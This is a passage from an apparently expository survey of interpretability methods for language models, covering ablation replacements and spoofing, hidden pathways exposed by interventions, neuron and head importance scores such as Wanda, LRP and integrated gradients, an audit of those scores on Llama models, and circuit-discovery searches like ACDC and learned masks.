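$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\left[D\big(M(X)\,\|\,M_A(X,a)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the full model's output, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output when the component has the value $a$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Gradient descent adjusts the constant, starting from the mean, by repeatedly making small changes that reduce the divergence. The average divergence that remains is the component's loss gap. A small gap means a fixed value does nearly as well as the component's real output.

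They also prove that no replacement that ignores the prompt can give a smaller gap. Let $g(a)$ be the average divergence when the component always has the value $a$. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular constant, so neither can do better than the constant with the smallest $g$. Resample ablation uses a random value $V$, drawn without regard to the prompt, so its gap is the average of $g(V)$. An average can't be lower than the smallest value that goes into it:

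$$\mathbb{E}[g(V)] \ge g(a^*)$$

For example, suppose resampling gives 0 half the time, with $g(0)=0.4$, and 1 half the time, with $g(1)=0.2$. The average gap is then 0.3, while always using 1 gives a gap of 0.2. Deletion can't explain the extra 0.1, because the constant 1 also contains no information about the prompt. Li and Janson therefore attribute the whole difference to spoofing.

The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation or Gaussian noise, since both use values that depend on the prompt. It also assumes the researcher has found the best constant, but gradient descent only approximates it.

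Li and Janson tested how much the choice of replacement matters by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers, one at a time, on indirect-object sentences.

| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
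| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over altered prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation was only 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation. By Li and Janson's argument, spoofing accounts for the other 89%. By the same argument, it accounts for about two-thirds of the gap under mean ablation and more than four-fifths under resample ablation.

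The last column matters more for pruning because pruning depends on the order of the components, not the size of their scores. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the components in the same order. Optimal ablation agreed most with counterfactual ablation. Zero ablation agreed much less than the other methods, so it would often lead a researcher to keep different components. Li and Janson chose counterfactual ablation as the comparison because they consider it the best of the earlier methods at isolating deletion, but nobody knows the true order.

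Counterfactual ablation can also spoof. Its average gap is more than eight times that of optimal ablation, but the two gaps are close for the median component, so a few components probably have very large counterfactual gaps. One possible reason is that a head that normally copies "John" instead copies "Gary" from the altered prompt.

Optimal ablation cannot explain an answer using only the prompt that produced it. If the researcher fits the constant on one prompt, the best constant is the component's normal output on that prompt, so the gap is zero for every component. Mean ablation has the same problem, because the mean over one prompt is also the normal output. Both methods need a set of prompts on which the answer varies, even if the researcher only wants to explain the answer to one of them.

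Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation does not remove all spoofing. If every possible value of a component points strongly to some particular answer, no constant can represent "no information". They also don't claim to have a precise definition of importance. The smallest gap measures how well the model could do without the component, which is what they set out to learn, but a researcher might reasonably ask a different question.

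### Whether a fitted constant carries information about the task

A constant carries no information about the current prompt, but it might still help with the task. Fitting hundreds of constants could act as mild retraining by making the remaining components do something they don't normally do. The pruned model would then match the full model's output through a different computation.

Li and Janson tested whether the constants could create the behaviour by themselves. If so, random connections should do nearly as well as carefully chosen ones. They compared random and chosen subnetworks of 400 to 500 connections on the indirect-object task, measuring how far each diverged from the full model.

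| Ablation | Random connections | Chosen connections |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.53 | 0.26 |
| Resample | 6.53 | 1.78 |
| Counterfactual | 4.26 | 0.19 |
| Optimal | 2.72 | 0.18 |

Random subnetworks did better with fitted constants than with any other replacement, but still far worse than the chosen ones. On the task of completing a year, the divergence with fitted constants was 0.90 for random connections and 0.03 for chosen ones. Li and Janson fitted the constants for only 200 rounds in this test, compared with 10,000 in their main experiments, but in a smaller check, more fitting did not help the random subnetworks much.

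This is good evidence that constants can't produce the behaviour from arbitrary parts of the model. But because the search selected connections and constants together, it could still have found a route that can do the task but that the full model doesn't use. Li and Janson accept that this can happen when several routes lead to the same answer. They consider it unlikely on complex tasks, where unused duplicate mechanisms would waste the model's capacity, but they don't test that claim.

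How researchers fit the constants can reduce or worsen the problem. When searching for subnetworks, Li and Janson used one constant per head or layer rather than one for each of the 32,491 connections, because separate constants might add computational power that the model didn't have. They also fitted the constants to the full model's outputs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find subnetworks, fits them to the task's correct answers, which rewards constants that correct the full model's mistakes.

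### Retraining the model after removal

Another way to avoid distribution shift is to train the model with the replacement value. In remove-and-retrain, the researcher replaces some information with a neutral value such as zero, retrains the model with that value in place, and measures how much worse it performs. During retraining, the model can learn to treat the value as missing information. Hooker and colleagues used a version of this method in 2019 to study the importance of input features, and the same idea could apply to heads or neurons.

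If a model is retrained after a part is removed, the remaining parts may learn to do what that part did, as happened with the word vectors that Li, Monroe and Jurafsky studied. A head would then look unimportant even though the original model relied on it. Remove-and-retrain can show whether the task requires a component, but the answer being explained came from the original model, not the retrained one.

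A developer could prepare for ablation by using dropout, which randomly switches components off during the original training. Zero would then be a normal output for a component, and nobody would have to change the model afterwards. Li and Janson point out, however, that dropout rewards the model for spreading the same work over many components, so that it still works when any of them is missing. The measurements would be more accurate, but there might no longer be a small set of components to find.

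### How far interventions push a model from its normal states

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof that replacing individual neurons' values tends to create abnormal states. Suppose that two neurons' normal values fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough replacements, this happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

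They also compared normal and altered states in real models for three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping a learned part of the state between prompts. In all three, the altered states differed from the normal ones more than the normal ones differed from each other. They did not measure zero or mean ablation.

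An experiment can still be valid if it puts the model in an abnormal state. Li and Janson note that a neuron's value is usually almost predictable from the others in its layer, so nearly any change to one neuron creates a combination that never occurs in normal runs. This abnormality is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. Grant and colleagues agree and are mainly concerned about changes that activate a hidden pathway, a part of the model that is inactive in normal runs but affects the output after an intervention.

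They built a small network to show how this can mislead. It sorts inputs into class A or class B using three units, and a positive total means A. The third unit takes a state of four numbers, adds the first two, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive. It is silent on every normal input. Grant and colleagues then added the average difference between A and B states to two inputs from class B. Both outputs changed to A, which would seem to confirm that the added difference is what the network uses to recognise A. But one of the altered states was (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stayed silent, and the third produced the entire score:

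$$0.5 + 0.5 - 1 - (-0.5) = 0.5$$

The answer was as expected, but it came from a unit that plays no part in normal runs. Grant and colleagues also show that an intervention can seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another. They recommend repeating interventions in different contexts and reporting how far the states moved.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether that distance reveals the problem. They planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small and three larger models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she". The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. After each intervention, they switched the planted pathways off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had succeeded only because of those pathways.

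Distance from the model's normal states was a poor guide to whether an intervention worked through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen scored two common distance measures on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. On the pronoun task, the scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.46 across the four models, so interventions that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to normal states than those that worked through the model's normal mechanism. They suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to trigger a hidden pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one.

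Looking at the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each neuron in those layers to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. This scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

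In the unmodified models, no more than 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This low rate is reassuring because the test detected 80% to 94% of the planted pathways that used such neurons. However, it detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that used abnormal combinations of normal values, so it can't rule out pathways of that kind in the unmodified models.

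Methods that search for an effective intervention were more vulnerable. Liu and Chen used gradient descent to find a part of the state that would change the answer when they swapped it between prompts. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were of the kinds that push neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the successes relied mainly on those pathways. On GPT-2 small, penalizing abnormal activity in later layers reduced the share from nearly all to under 5%. They did not test optimal ablation, which also fits values by gradient descent but aims to preserve the answer rather than change it. A similar penalty might also help optimal ablation.

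These experiments also altered the model at only one place at a time. Pruning may replace thousands of connections at once, which probably disturbs the model more, and the choice of replacement can decide the result. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that subnetworks for a code-documentation task scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third under mean ablation.

In other cases, the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had seen examples in which every sum was one too high, and so answered "3+3" with 7. Ablating a group of heads made it return to ordinary addition on every test prompt, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to the prompt. Spoofing is a much less likely explanation when different replacements give the same result.

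For a single answer such as "John", counterfactual ablation seems the best starting point if a matching altered prompt exists, because the alteration shows which information the researcher is removing. The researcher can then repeat the test with several altered prompts, and with a mean or optimal constant fitted on similar sentences, to find which components look important only with one particular replacement.

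## Scoring neurons and heads by importance

Removing components one at a time measures each one's effect directly but requires a separate run for each. That is practical for the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so testing each one on 128 prompts would take about 59 million runs, or more than a month at 20 runs per second. Researchers therefore rely on importance scores, which use a small number of runs to estimate the effect of removing each component.

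The table lists the main scores. In it, $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $m$ is the measure under study, such as the logit difference. A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model. A backward pass works from the output back to the start and computes how the output depends on all the components in a single run. It takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass.

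| Score | Formula | Cost | Depends on the answer under study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | $\lvert w_{ij}\rvert$ | No runs | No |
| Mean activation | $\mathbb{E}\,\lvert a_i\rvert$ | One forward pass per prompt | No |
| Wanda | $\lvert w_{ij}\rvert\,\lVert a_i\rVert_2$ | One forward pass per prompt | No |
| Optimal Brain Damage | $\tfrac{1}{2}h_{kk}w_k^2$ | One forward pass and one backward pass for curvature per example | Only through the training loss |
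| Optimal Brain Surgeon | $\dfrac{w_k^2}{2[H^{-1}]_{kk}}$ | As above, plus a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights | Only through the training loss |
| Gradient times activation | $a_i\,\dfrac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$ | One forward and one backward pass per prompt | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | $a_i\displaystyle\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}(t\,a)\,dt$ | One forward and one backward pass per step, often with 16 steps or more | Yes |
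| Layer-wise relevance propagation | $\displaystyle\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$ | One forward and one modified backward pass per prompt | Yes |

### Weights, curvature and activations

Pruning by weight magnitude takes the least compute. It ranks the weights by absolute size and removes the smallest first. The ranking doesn't depend on the prompt, so it is the same for the apple sentence as for a chemistry question and can't explain the answer to either. Magnitude is also a poor guide to which parts the model needs. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* that a neuron with large weights may never be active.

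Optimal Brain Damage, the method of Le Cun, Denker and Solla, also takes into account how sensitive the loss is to each weight. (The loss is the error that training reduces.) Changing weight $k$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the loss by about

$$g_k\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}h_{kk}\,\delta^2$$

where $g_k$ is the slope of the loss and $h_{kk}$ is its curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Training should leave the loss near a minimum, where the slope is zero, so Le Cun and colleagues kept only the curvature term. Removing the weight means $\delta = -w_k$, which gives the formula in the table.

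Suppose one weight is 2 with a curvature of 0.1, and another is 0.5 with a curvature of 4. The estimated costs of removing them are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)(2^2) = 0.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(4)(0.5^2) = 0.5$$

Magnitude pruning removes the weight of 0.5 first because it is smaller, but Optimal Brain Damage starts with the weight of 2 because the loss is much less sensitive to it.

Le Cun and colleagues ignored the curvature between pairs of weights, which determines how the effect of changing one weight depends on another. Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon includes it and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each removal. If the two weights above have a shared curvature of 0.6, the method removes the weight of 2, raises the other from 0.5 to 0.8, and increases the loss by only 0.02 instead of 0.2. Adjusting the weights is useful for compression, but for explanation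 it has the same fault as retraining, since the weight of 0.8 was not part of the model that gave the answer. The full matrix of curvatures would have more than 10^16 entries for GPT-2 small, so using the method on a language model requires approximating the matrix.

Both second-order scores have another problem when used to explain one answer. Training does not minimize the logit difference on a particular prompt, so its slope is usually not zero. With a slope of 0.3, removing the weight of 2 would change the measure by 0.6 through the slope alone, three times the 0.2 from curvature in the example.

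Mean activation and Wanda take less compute because they need only forward passes. Mean activation ranks neurons by their average absolute output. Wanda (from "weights and activations") multiplies the size of each weight by the overall size of the activations that reach it. A weight of 2 with an input of size 0.1 scores 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 3 scores 1.5. These scores depend on the prompt but not on the question asked about it, so they would be the same for "Why John rather than Mary?" and "Why John rather than the?", even though different heads may matter for each.

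### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the measure changes as a component's activation changes. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates how much the measure would fall if the component were set to zero. For example, if a neuron's activation is 2 and the gradient of the logit difference is 0.6, removing the neuron would lower the logit difference by an estimated 1.2.

For a different replacement value $a'$, the estimate is $(a - a')$ times the gradient. This method is called attribution patching. For example, if $a'$ is 0.5, the neuron's activation on an altered prompt, the estimated fall is 0.9. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so scoring 458,752 neurons takes about as long as scoring one.

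The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to the replacement value, which is often false. Suppose the logit of "John" rises by 3 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. At an activation of 2 the gradient is zero, so the neuron scores zero, yet removing it would lower the logit by 3.

Attribution patching can make serious mistakes on the indirect-object task. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that at high sparsity it removes the S-inhibition heads, which reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name. In the apple sentence, these heads help stop the model from answering "Mary". Gu and colleagues therefore use attribution patching only for a rough first selection, then train a mask on the remaining connections. They report that this was 46% faster than the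 methods they compared it with and no less faithful.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with changing gradients by averaging them along a path from a baseline, usually zero, to the normal activation. For the neuron with an activation of 2, the gradient is 3 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 1.5. Multiplying this average by 2 gives the correct effect of 3.

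The score is exact here because only one neuron's activation changes along the path. Researchers usually scale many components together to save time, and the scores then add up to the effect of removing them all. But a single score can differ from the effect of removing that component alone. For example, if the measure is the product of two neurons' activations, both equal to 1, each neuron scores ½, although removing either one reduces the measure from 1 to 0.

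### Early results on attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used gradients to decide which attention heads a model could do without. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$, equal to 1 in the normal model and 0 if the head is off, and measured how quickly the loss $L$ changes with it:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|A_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial A_h(x)}\right|$$

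The second form is gradient times activation, summed over the entries of the head's output $A_h(x)$. Taking the absolute value before averaging matters because a head may lower the loss on some examples and raise it on others, and these effects could otherwise cancel, leaving the head with a score near zero. Michel and colleagues also rescaled the scores within each layer before comparing heads across layers.

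"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" (Michel et al., 2019) studied two models. One translates English into French and has 16 heads in each attention layer. The other is BERT, an earlier language model from Google with 144 heads, which was used to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When heads were removed one at a time from the part of the translation model that reads the English sentence, only 8 of the 96 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and in four of those cases the translations improved.

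They then removed heads in order of $I_h$. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, and about 40% of BERT's, before performance fell noticeably. Most of the translation model's heads could therefore be removed individually but not together, probably because heads can compensate for one another. A gradient computed on the full model can't show this, because it describes small changes to one head while all the others are still active.

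The study helped show that many heads are redundant, but its aim was to make the model smaller, and it measured average performance over a whole dataset. A head with a low $I_h$ could therefore still have determined a particular translation.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In the same year, Voita and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to study attention heads in translation. LRP starts with the value of the output under study and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, in proportion to what each contributed. For an ordinary weighted sum, the share that passes from unit $j$ back to unit $i$ is

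$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

where $z_j$ is the total input to unit $j$ and $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ has already received. Suppose unit $j$ has a relevance of 4 and two inputs. One has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, so it contributes 6. The other has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. They receive relevances of 3 and 1. The second input is more active but less relevant, which mean activation would miss.

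A unit's score is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds, and a single weight's score is the share that passes through it. Scores can become very large when contributions nearly cancel. For example, if the contributions are 6 and −5, their total is 1, and a relevance of 4 splits into 24 and −20. Hatefi and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, but it makes almost no difference in a case like this. They also use special rules for attention, where the model multiplies activations together as well as adding them.

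Hatefi and colleagues compared the time and memory that LRP and Wanda needed on TinyLlama, a small Llama-style model. For a text of 2,048 tokens, LRP took about 5 seconds and 60 gigabytes, while Wanda took about 1 second and 5 gigabytes.

### Using relevance scores to find and remove behaviours

Hatefi and colleagues score every component on a set of example texts, average the scores and set the lowest-scoring components to zero. Scoring on general web text identifies components that the model can do without in general, while scoring on indirect-object sentences identifies the components the model uses for that one task.

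They first tested LRP as a compression method, measuring the damage by perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have a perplexity of 10. Removing half the weights in every row of Llama-3-8B's weight matrices raised perplexity from 6.13 to 9.82 with LRP, 9.86 with Wanda and 206.82 with weight magnitude. Wanda also retained slightly more accuracy on other tests, so LRP's extra computation brought little benefit for compression with the 128 texts the researchers used.

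LRP did better at finding a subnetwork for the indirect-object task in OPT-125M, a Meta model about the size of GPT-2 small. The experiment used six sets of 128 sentences, removed components in order of score, and tracked how many could be removed before accuracy fell. In the feed-forward layers, LRP and Wanda gave much smaller subnetworks of weights than gradients did, and LRP gave the smallest. Wanda worked best when weights were compared only within the same row of a matrix, while LRP and gradients worked better when weights were ranked across the whole model.

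None of the scores worked well for removing whole attention heads. Hatefi and colleagues conclude that OPT's heads all work together on the task. The poor results could also come from setting the removed heads to zero. Wang and colleagues used mean values instead when they isolated 26 heads in GPT-2 small. Accuracy is also a loose test of how well a pruned model matches the full one.

To correct unwanted behaviour in OPT, Hatefi and colleagues scored its neurons on 93 prompts that led to highly toxic responses and on 128 ordinary web texts, then subtracted the toxic scores from the ordinary ones. The neurons with the lowest resulting scores mattered for the toxic responses but little for other text. Removing 100 of them, about 0.3% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, lowered average toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text.

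They used the same method on 53 prompts that made the model repeat itself, such as "Love is something that". Removing about 7,000 weights, or 0.03% of those in the layers they targeted, made the responses less repetitive. LRP worked better than Wanda or gradients in both cases.

These removals are evidence that the chosen components affect the behaviour, which a score alone could not provide. However, for individual prompts, the researchers tested the removals on the same prompts they used to choose the components, so it is unclear how well the corrections carry over to new prompts. Some toxic responses also did not improve.

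### An audit of seven scores

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth et al., July 2026) tested how well different scores predict the damage from removing a component. The models were Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and three Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. The components were rows of weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers. Each row produces one number in a layer's output, and removing the row sets that number to zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows.

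The comparison included random scores, weight magnitude, mean activation, Wanda, LRP, integrated gradients and a consensus score, which averages a row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients. The scores that need data were computed from 128 short Wikipedia passages. LRP and integrated gradients used the next-token prediction loss as their measure.

For each score, they ran two tests. Least-relevant-first removal zeroes the rows with the lowest scores, which should do little damage if the score is good. Most-relevant-first removal zeroes the rows with the highest scores, which should do a lot. They call the difference in perplexity the validity gap:

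$$\text{Gap} = \text{perplexity}_{\text{most relevant removed}} - \text{perplexity}_{\text{least relevant removed}}$$

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of rows removed. The unpruned model's perplexity is 10.6.

| Score | Least relevant removed | Most relevant removed | Validity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 |
| Weight magnitude | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 976,135 |
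| Wanda (summed over each row) | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 |
| LRP | 830 | 8.32 million | 8.32 million |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million |
| Consensus | 66 | 1.54 million | 1.54 million |

The three scores that trace the output back through the model were far better than the others at finding rows to remove. Removing the rows with the lowest mean activation raised the model's perplexity above 128,000, which is worse than if it had given the same probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

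Pruning by consensus score gave the best result, but it still raised perplexity from the unpruned model's 10.6 to 66 and lowered average accuracy on eight other language tests from 67% to 39%. With LRP, accuracy was 29%, no better than with mean activation or random removal, even though LRP's perplexity was almost 170 times lower than mean activation's. Removing 10% of the rows by consensus score was much less harmful, with a perplexity of 16 and an accuracy of 58%.

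The validity gap can also be misleading. LRP has the largest gap in the table, but removing its lowest-scoring rows raised perplexity much more than removing those of integrated gradients. Its gap is larger only because removing its highest-scoring rows gave a perplexity of 8.32 million, compared with 1.40 million for integrated gradients. The model no longer works at either perplexity, so this difference is little help in judging which score is better. The perplexity after least-relevant-first removal is more useful.

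On that measure, the consensus score was best in four of the five models. In Gemma-3-12B, integrated gradients did slightly better, at 135 compared with 141. LRP did better than integrated gradients in the two smallest models but not in the other three, so the best score for one model may not be best for another.

Eswar and colleagues also checked whether the scores had found the right rows or only the right layers. They removed the same number of rows from each layer as each scoring method had, but chose the rows at random. With integrated gradients, this raised perplexity from 98 to 1,301, so the choice of rows within layers mattered a lot. With LRP, random rows gave lower perplexity than LRP's own choices (459 compared with 830), and the same happened in Qwen3-8B (649 compared with 724). Nearly all of LRP's advantage over fully random removal therefore came from how many rows it removed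 from each layer, which is not enough to support an explanation that names particular neurons.

Another control gives reason for caution about differences between the better scores. The researchers shuffled the ranks from integrated gradients before averaging them with LRP's. Perplexity fell from 830 to 119, even though adding noise should not improve LRP's ranking. A severalfold difference in perplexity at this level of damage may therefore result from how the removals happened to be spread across the model, rather than from a better estimate of each row's importance.

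Eswar and colleagues also argue that rows on which LRP and integrated gradients disagree are especially informative. When they removed only the rows that LRP placed in its lowest 30% but integrated gradients did not, perplexity was 28, better than the consensus score's 66. But the overlap between the two methods' lists implies that they removed only about 10% of all rows. If so, the result should be compared with removing 10% of rows by the consensus score, which gave a better perplexity of 16.

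The poor result that Eswar and colleagues got with Wanda is consistent with the good one that Hatefi and colleagues reported, because the two groups used its scores differently. Hatefi and colleagues removed the same share of individual weights from every row, keeping those with the highest Wanda scores. Eswar and colleagues added up the scores in each row, ranked rows across the whole model and removed entire rows. Wanda was not designed for that, and scores in different layers may not be on the same scale.

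The audit measures importance for predicting Wikipedia text, a much broader task than choosing "John" over "Mary". In the other half of the study, Eswar and colleagues removed rows to make chat models refuse more harmful requests. They found that removing rows selected using either LRP or integrated gradients could do this, although the two sets of rows were largely different.

### Stable rankings that are wrong

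Researchers often check an importance score by recomputing it on different data. If the ranking hardly changes, they may conclude that it is reliable. Eswar and colleagues ran this check by comparing the ranking of rows scored on 8 passages with the ranking from all 128. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the two rankings have the same order. The overlap is the number of rows in the lowest 30% of both rankings, divided by the number in the lowest 30% of at least one.

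| Score, on Llama-3.1-8B | Rank correlation | Overlap | Perplexity after removing the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda (summed over each row) | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.76 | 98 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 0.73 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.64 | 830 |

The two most stable rankings, mean activation and Wanda, were by far the worst for choosing what to remove. A ranking can be stable without measuring importance, as ranking neurons by their position in the layer would be. Mean activation and Wanda depend on the typical size of activations and weights, which eight passages are enough to estimate. LRP and integrated gradients also depend on which tokens came next in those passages, so their rankings change more.

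Wanda did worse with more data. Removing the rows it scored lowest gave a perplexity of 196,927 with 8 passages and 360,083 with 128. With integrated gradients, the same increase in data lowered perplexity from 123 to 98. The two methods' rankings of the rows had a correlation of −0.58, so rows that ranked high in one tended to rank low in the other.

When Eswar and colleagues scored rows on general web text instead of Wikipedia, the perplexity for integrated gradients rose from 98 to 206. The change in its ranking made the result worse, so the test is not evidence that instability is a good sign. For an explanation that names individual neurons, an overlap of 0.76 also means that some of the neurons named depend on which passages the researcher used. A ranking needs to be reasonably stable, but researchers can check whether it is right only by removing the parts it ranks.

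### Whether the audit avoids distribution shift

Zeroing 30% of a model's rows is likely to cause distribution shift. Eswar and colleagues argue that the validity gap solves this problem because it subtracts the perplexity in one test from the perplexity in the other, and both tests zero the same number of rows. Any general effect of zeroing should therefore cancel, and the gap would depend only on which rows each test removes.

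The argument works only if distribution shift is the same for both sets of rows, and there is good reason to think it isn't. Zeroing a row changes little if its output is normally close to zero, but it can change a lot if the output is always near 5, as with the neuron in the earlier example. Suppose removing the high-scoring rows does 1 unit of damage through lost information and 5 through distribution shift, while removing the low-scoring rows does 0.1 and 0.5. The gap is 6 − 0.6 = 5.4, of which 4.5 comes from distribution shift. Subtraction removes only the part of the shift's effect that both sets share. Measuring the gap in perplexity makes this worse because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss, so even equal increases in loss from distribution shift would not cancel.

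Eswar and colleagues also point out that removing rows at random produces a gap that is near zero or negative, so zeroing alone doesn't create the large positive gaps. The scores therefore contain some information about which rows are harmful to zero, though this comparison doesn't explain why zeroing them is harmful. Zeroing random rows is still a large shock to the model, and raised perplexity from 10.6 to 762,286. The random gap also varies enormously. In Gemma-3-12B it was about −3 billion, even though the "important" and "unimportant" rows were both chosen at random.

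This objection is weaker for the least-relevant-first results when perplexity rises only slightly. If zeroing a set of rows barely worsens the model's predictions, neither lost information nor distribution shift can have done much harm. With the consensus score, zeroing 5% of the rows in Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity only from 10.6 to 12.6, which is good evidence that the model can do without those rows on this kind of text. A large rise in perplexity is harder to interpret because either lost information or distribution shift could cause it.

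Integrated gradients may also have had an advantage in the audit. Eswar and colleagues computed it from a baseline of zero, so it estimates the effect of setting a row's output to zero, which is the same intervention they used to test it. They could check how much this matters by replacing each row's output with its average instead, which would only require adding a constant to the layer.

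## Finding a small subnetwork that keeps the decision

A ranking of components by importance doesn't settle which ones to keep. The simplest approach is to remove components from the bottom of the ranking until the output changes too much. But most scores estimate the effect of removing one component while all the others are running, and in a small subnetwork most of the others are gone. The search methods in this section therefore test components in the absence of others, or adjust many at once. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* writes the goal as

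$$\min_{G'}\;|G'| \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(G') \le L(G) + \varepsilon$$

where $G$ is the full model, $G'$ is the subnetwork, $|G'|$ is its size, $L$ is the error and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, or how much extra error the researcher will accept. To explain a decision, $L$ should measure the distance from the full model's output.

### Removing components one at a time

Conmy and colleagues introduced Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) in 2023. It removes connections greedily, which means that it settles each one before moving to the next:

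1. Run the full model on the prompts and on altered versions of them, and store the values that every connection carries.
2. Starting near the output, replace what one connection carries with its value from the altered prompt.
3. Measure how much further the output has moved from the full model's. If the increase is below the tolerance, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Work backwards towards the input until every connection has had its test.

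One sweep through GPT-2 small takes 32,491 runs per prompt, one for each connection. A more careful search would always remove the least important remaining connection, but it would have to test all the others again after every removal, about 528 million runs in total. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning* describes ACDC's computation as growing with the square of the number of connections, which fits the careful search better than the single sweep.

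Greedy removal can keep more components than necessary. Suppose a toy model has four heads. Heads A and B are redundant, and either one is enough to add 3 to the logit difference between "John" and "Mary". Head C adds 2 and head D subtracts 2. The tolerance is a total change of 0.5 in either direction.

| Test | Logit difference | Change from the full model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3 | 0 | |
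| Remove A | 3 | 0 | A stays out |
| Remove B as well | 0 | 3 | B goes back |
| Remove C instead | 1 | 2 | C goes back |
| Remove D instead | 5 | 2 | D goes back |

B alone would give a logit difference of 3, but the search ends with B, C and D because it never removes C and D together. The result also depends on the order of the search. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead.

The tolerance in ACDC applies to each removal separately, so small errors can add up. With a tolerance of 0.01, 300 removals could move the output by as much as 3. A limit on the total change avoids this, but removals early in the sweep can then use up the whole limit.

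### Learning a mask

Another approach is to adjust all the components at once by gradient descent. Each component gets a gate $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which mixes its normal value with its value on an altered prompt:

$$h_i = m_i\,h_i^{\text{normal}} + (1-m_i)\,h_i^{\text{altered}}$$

The model's weights stay frozen while training adjusts the gates to reduce the sum of the output error and a penalty on the number of open gates. In the toy model, closing the gates of C and D at the same rate leaves the logit difference at 3, so training can remove both to lower the penalty.

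Heads A and B cause a different problem. Suppose the model keeps its answer as long as their two gates add up to at least 1. Training could then leave both gates at 0.5, but a real subnetwork either keeps or removes each head. Rounding both gates up keeps a head the model doesn't need, and rounding both down changes the answer.

Most methods deal with this by making the gates random during training. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning* uses the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos and colleagues designed for this purpose:

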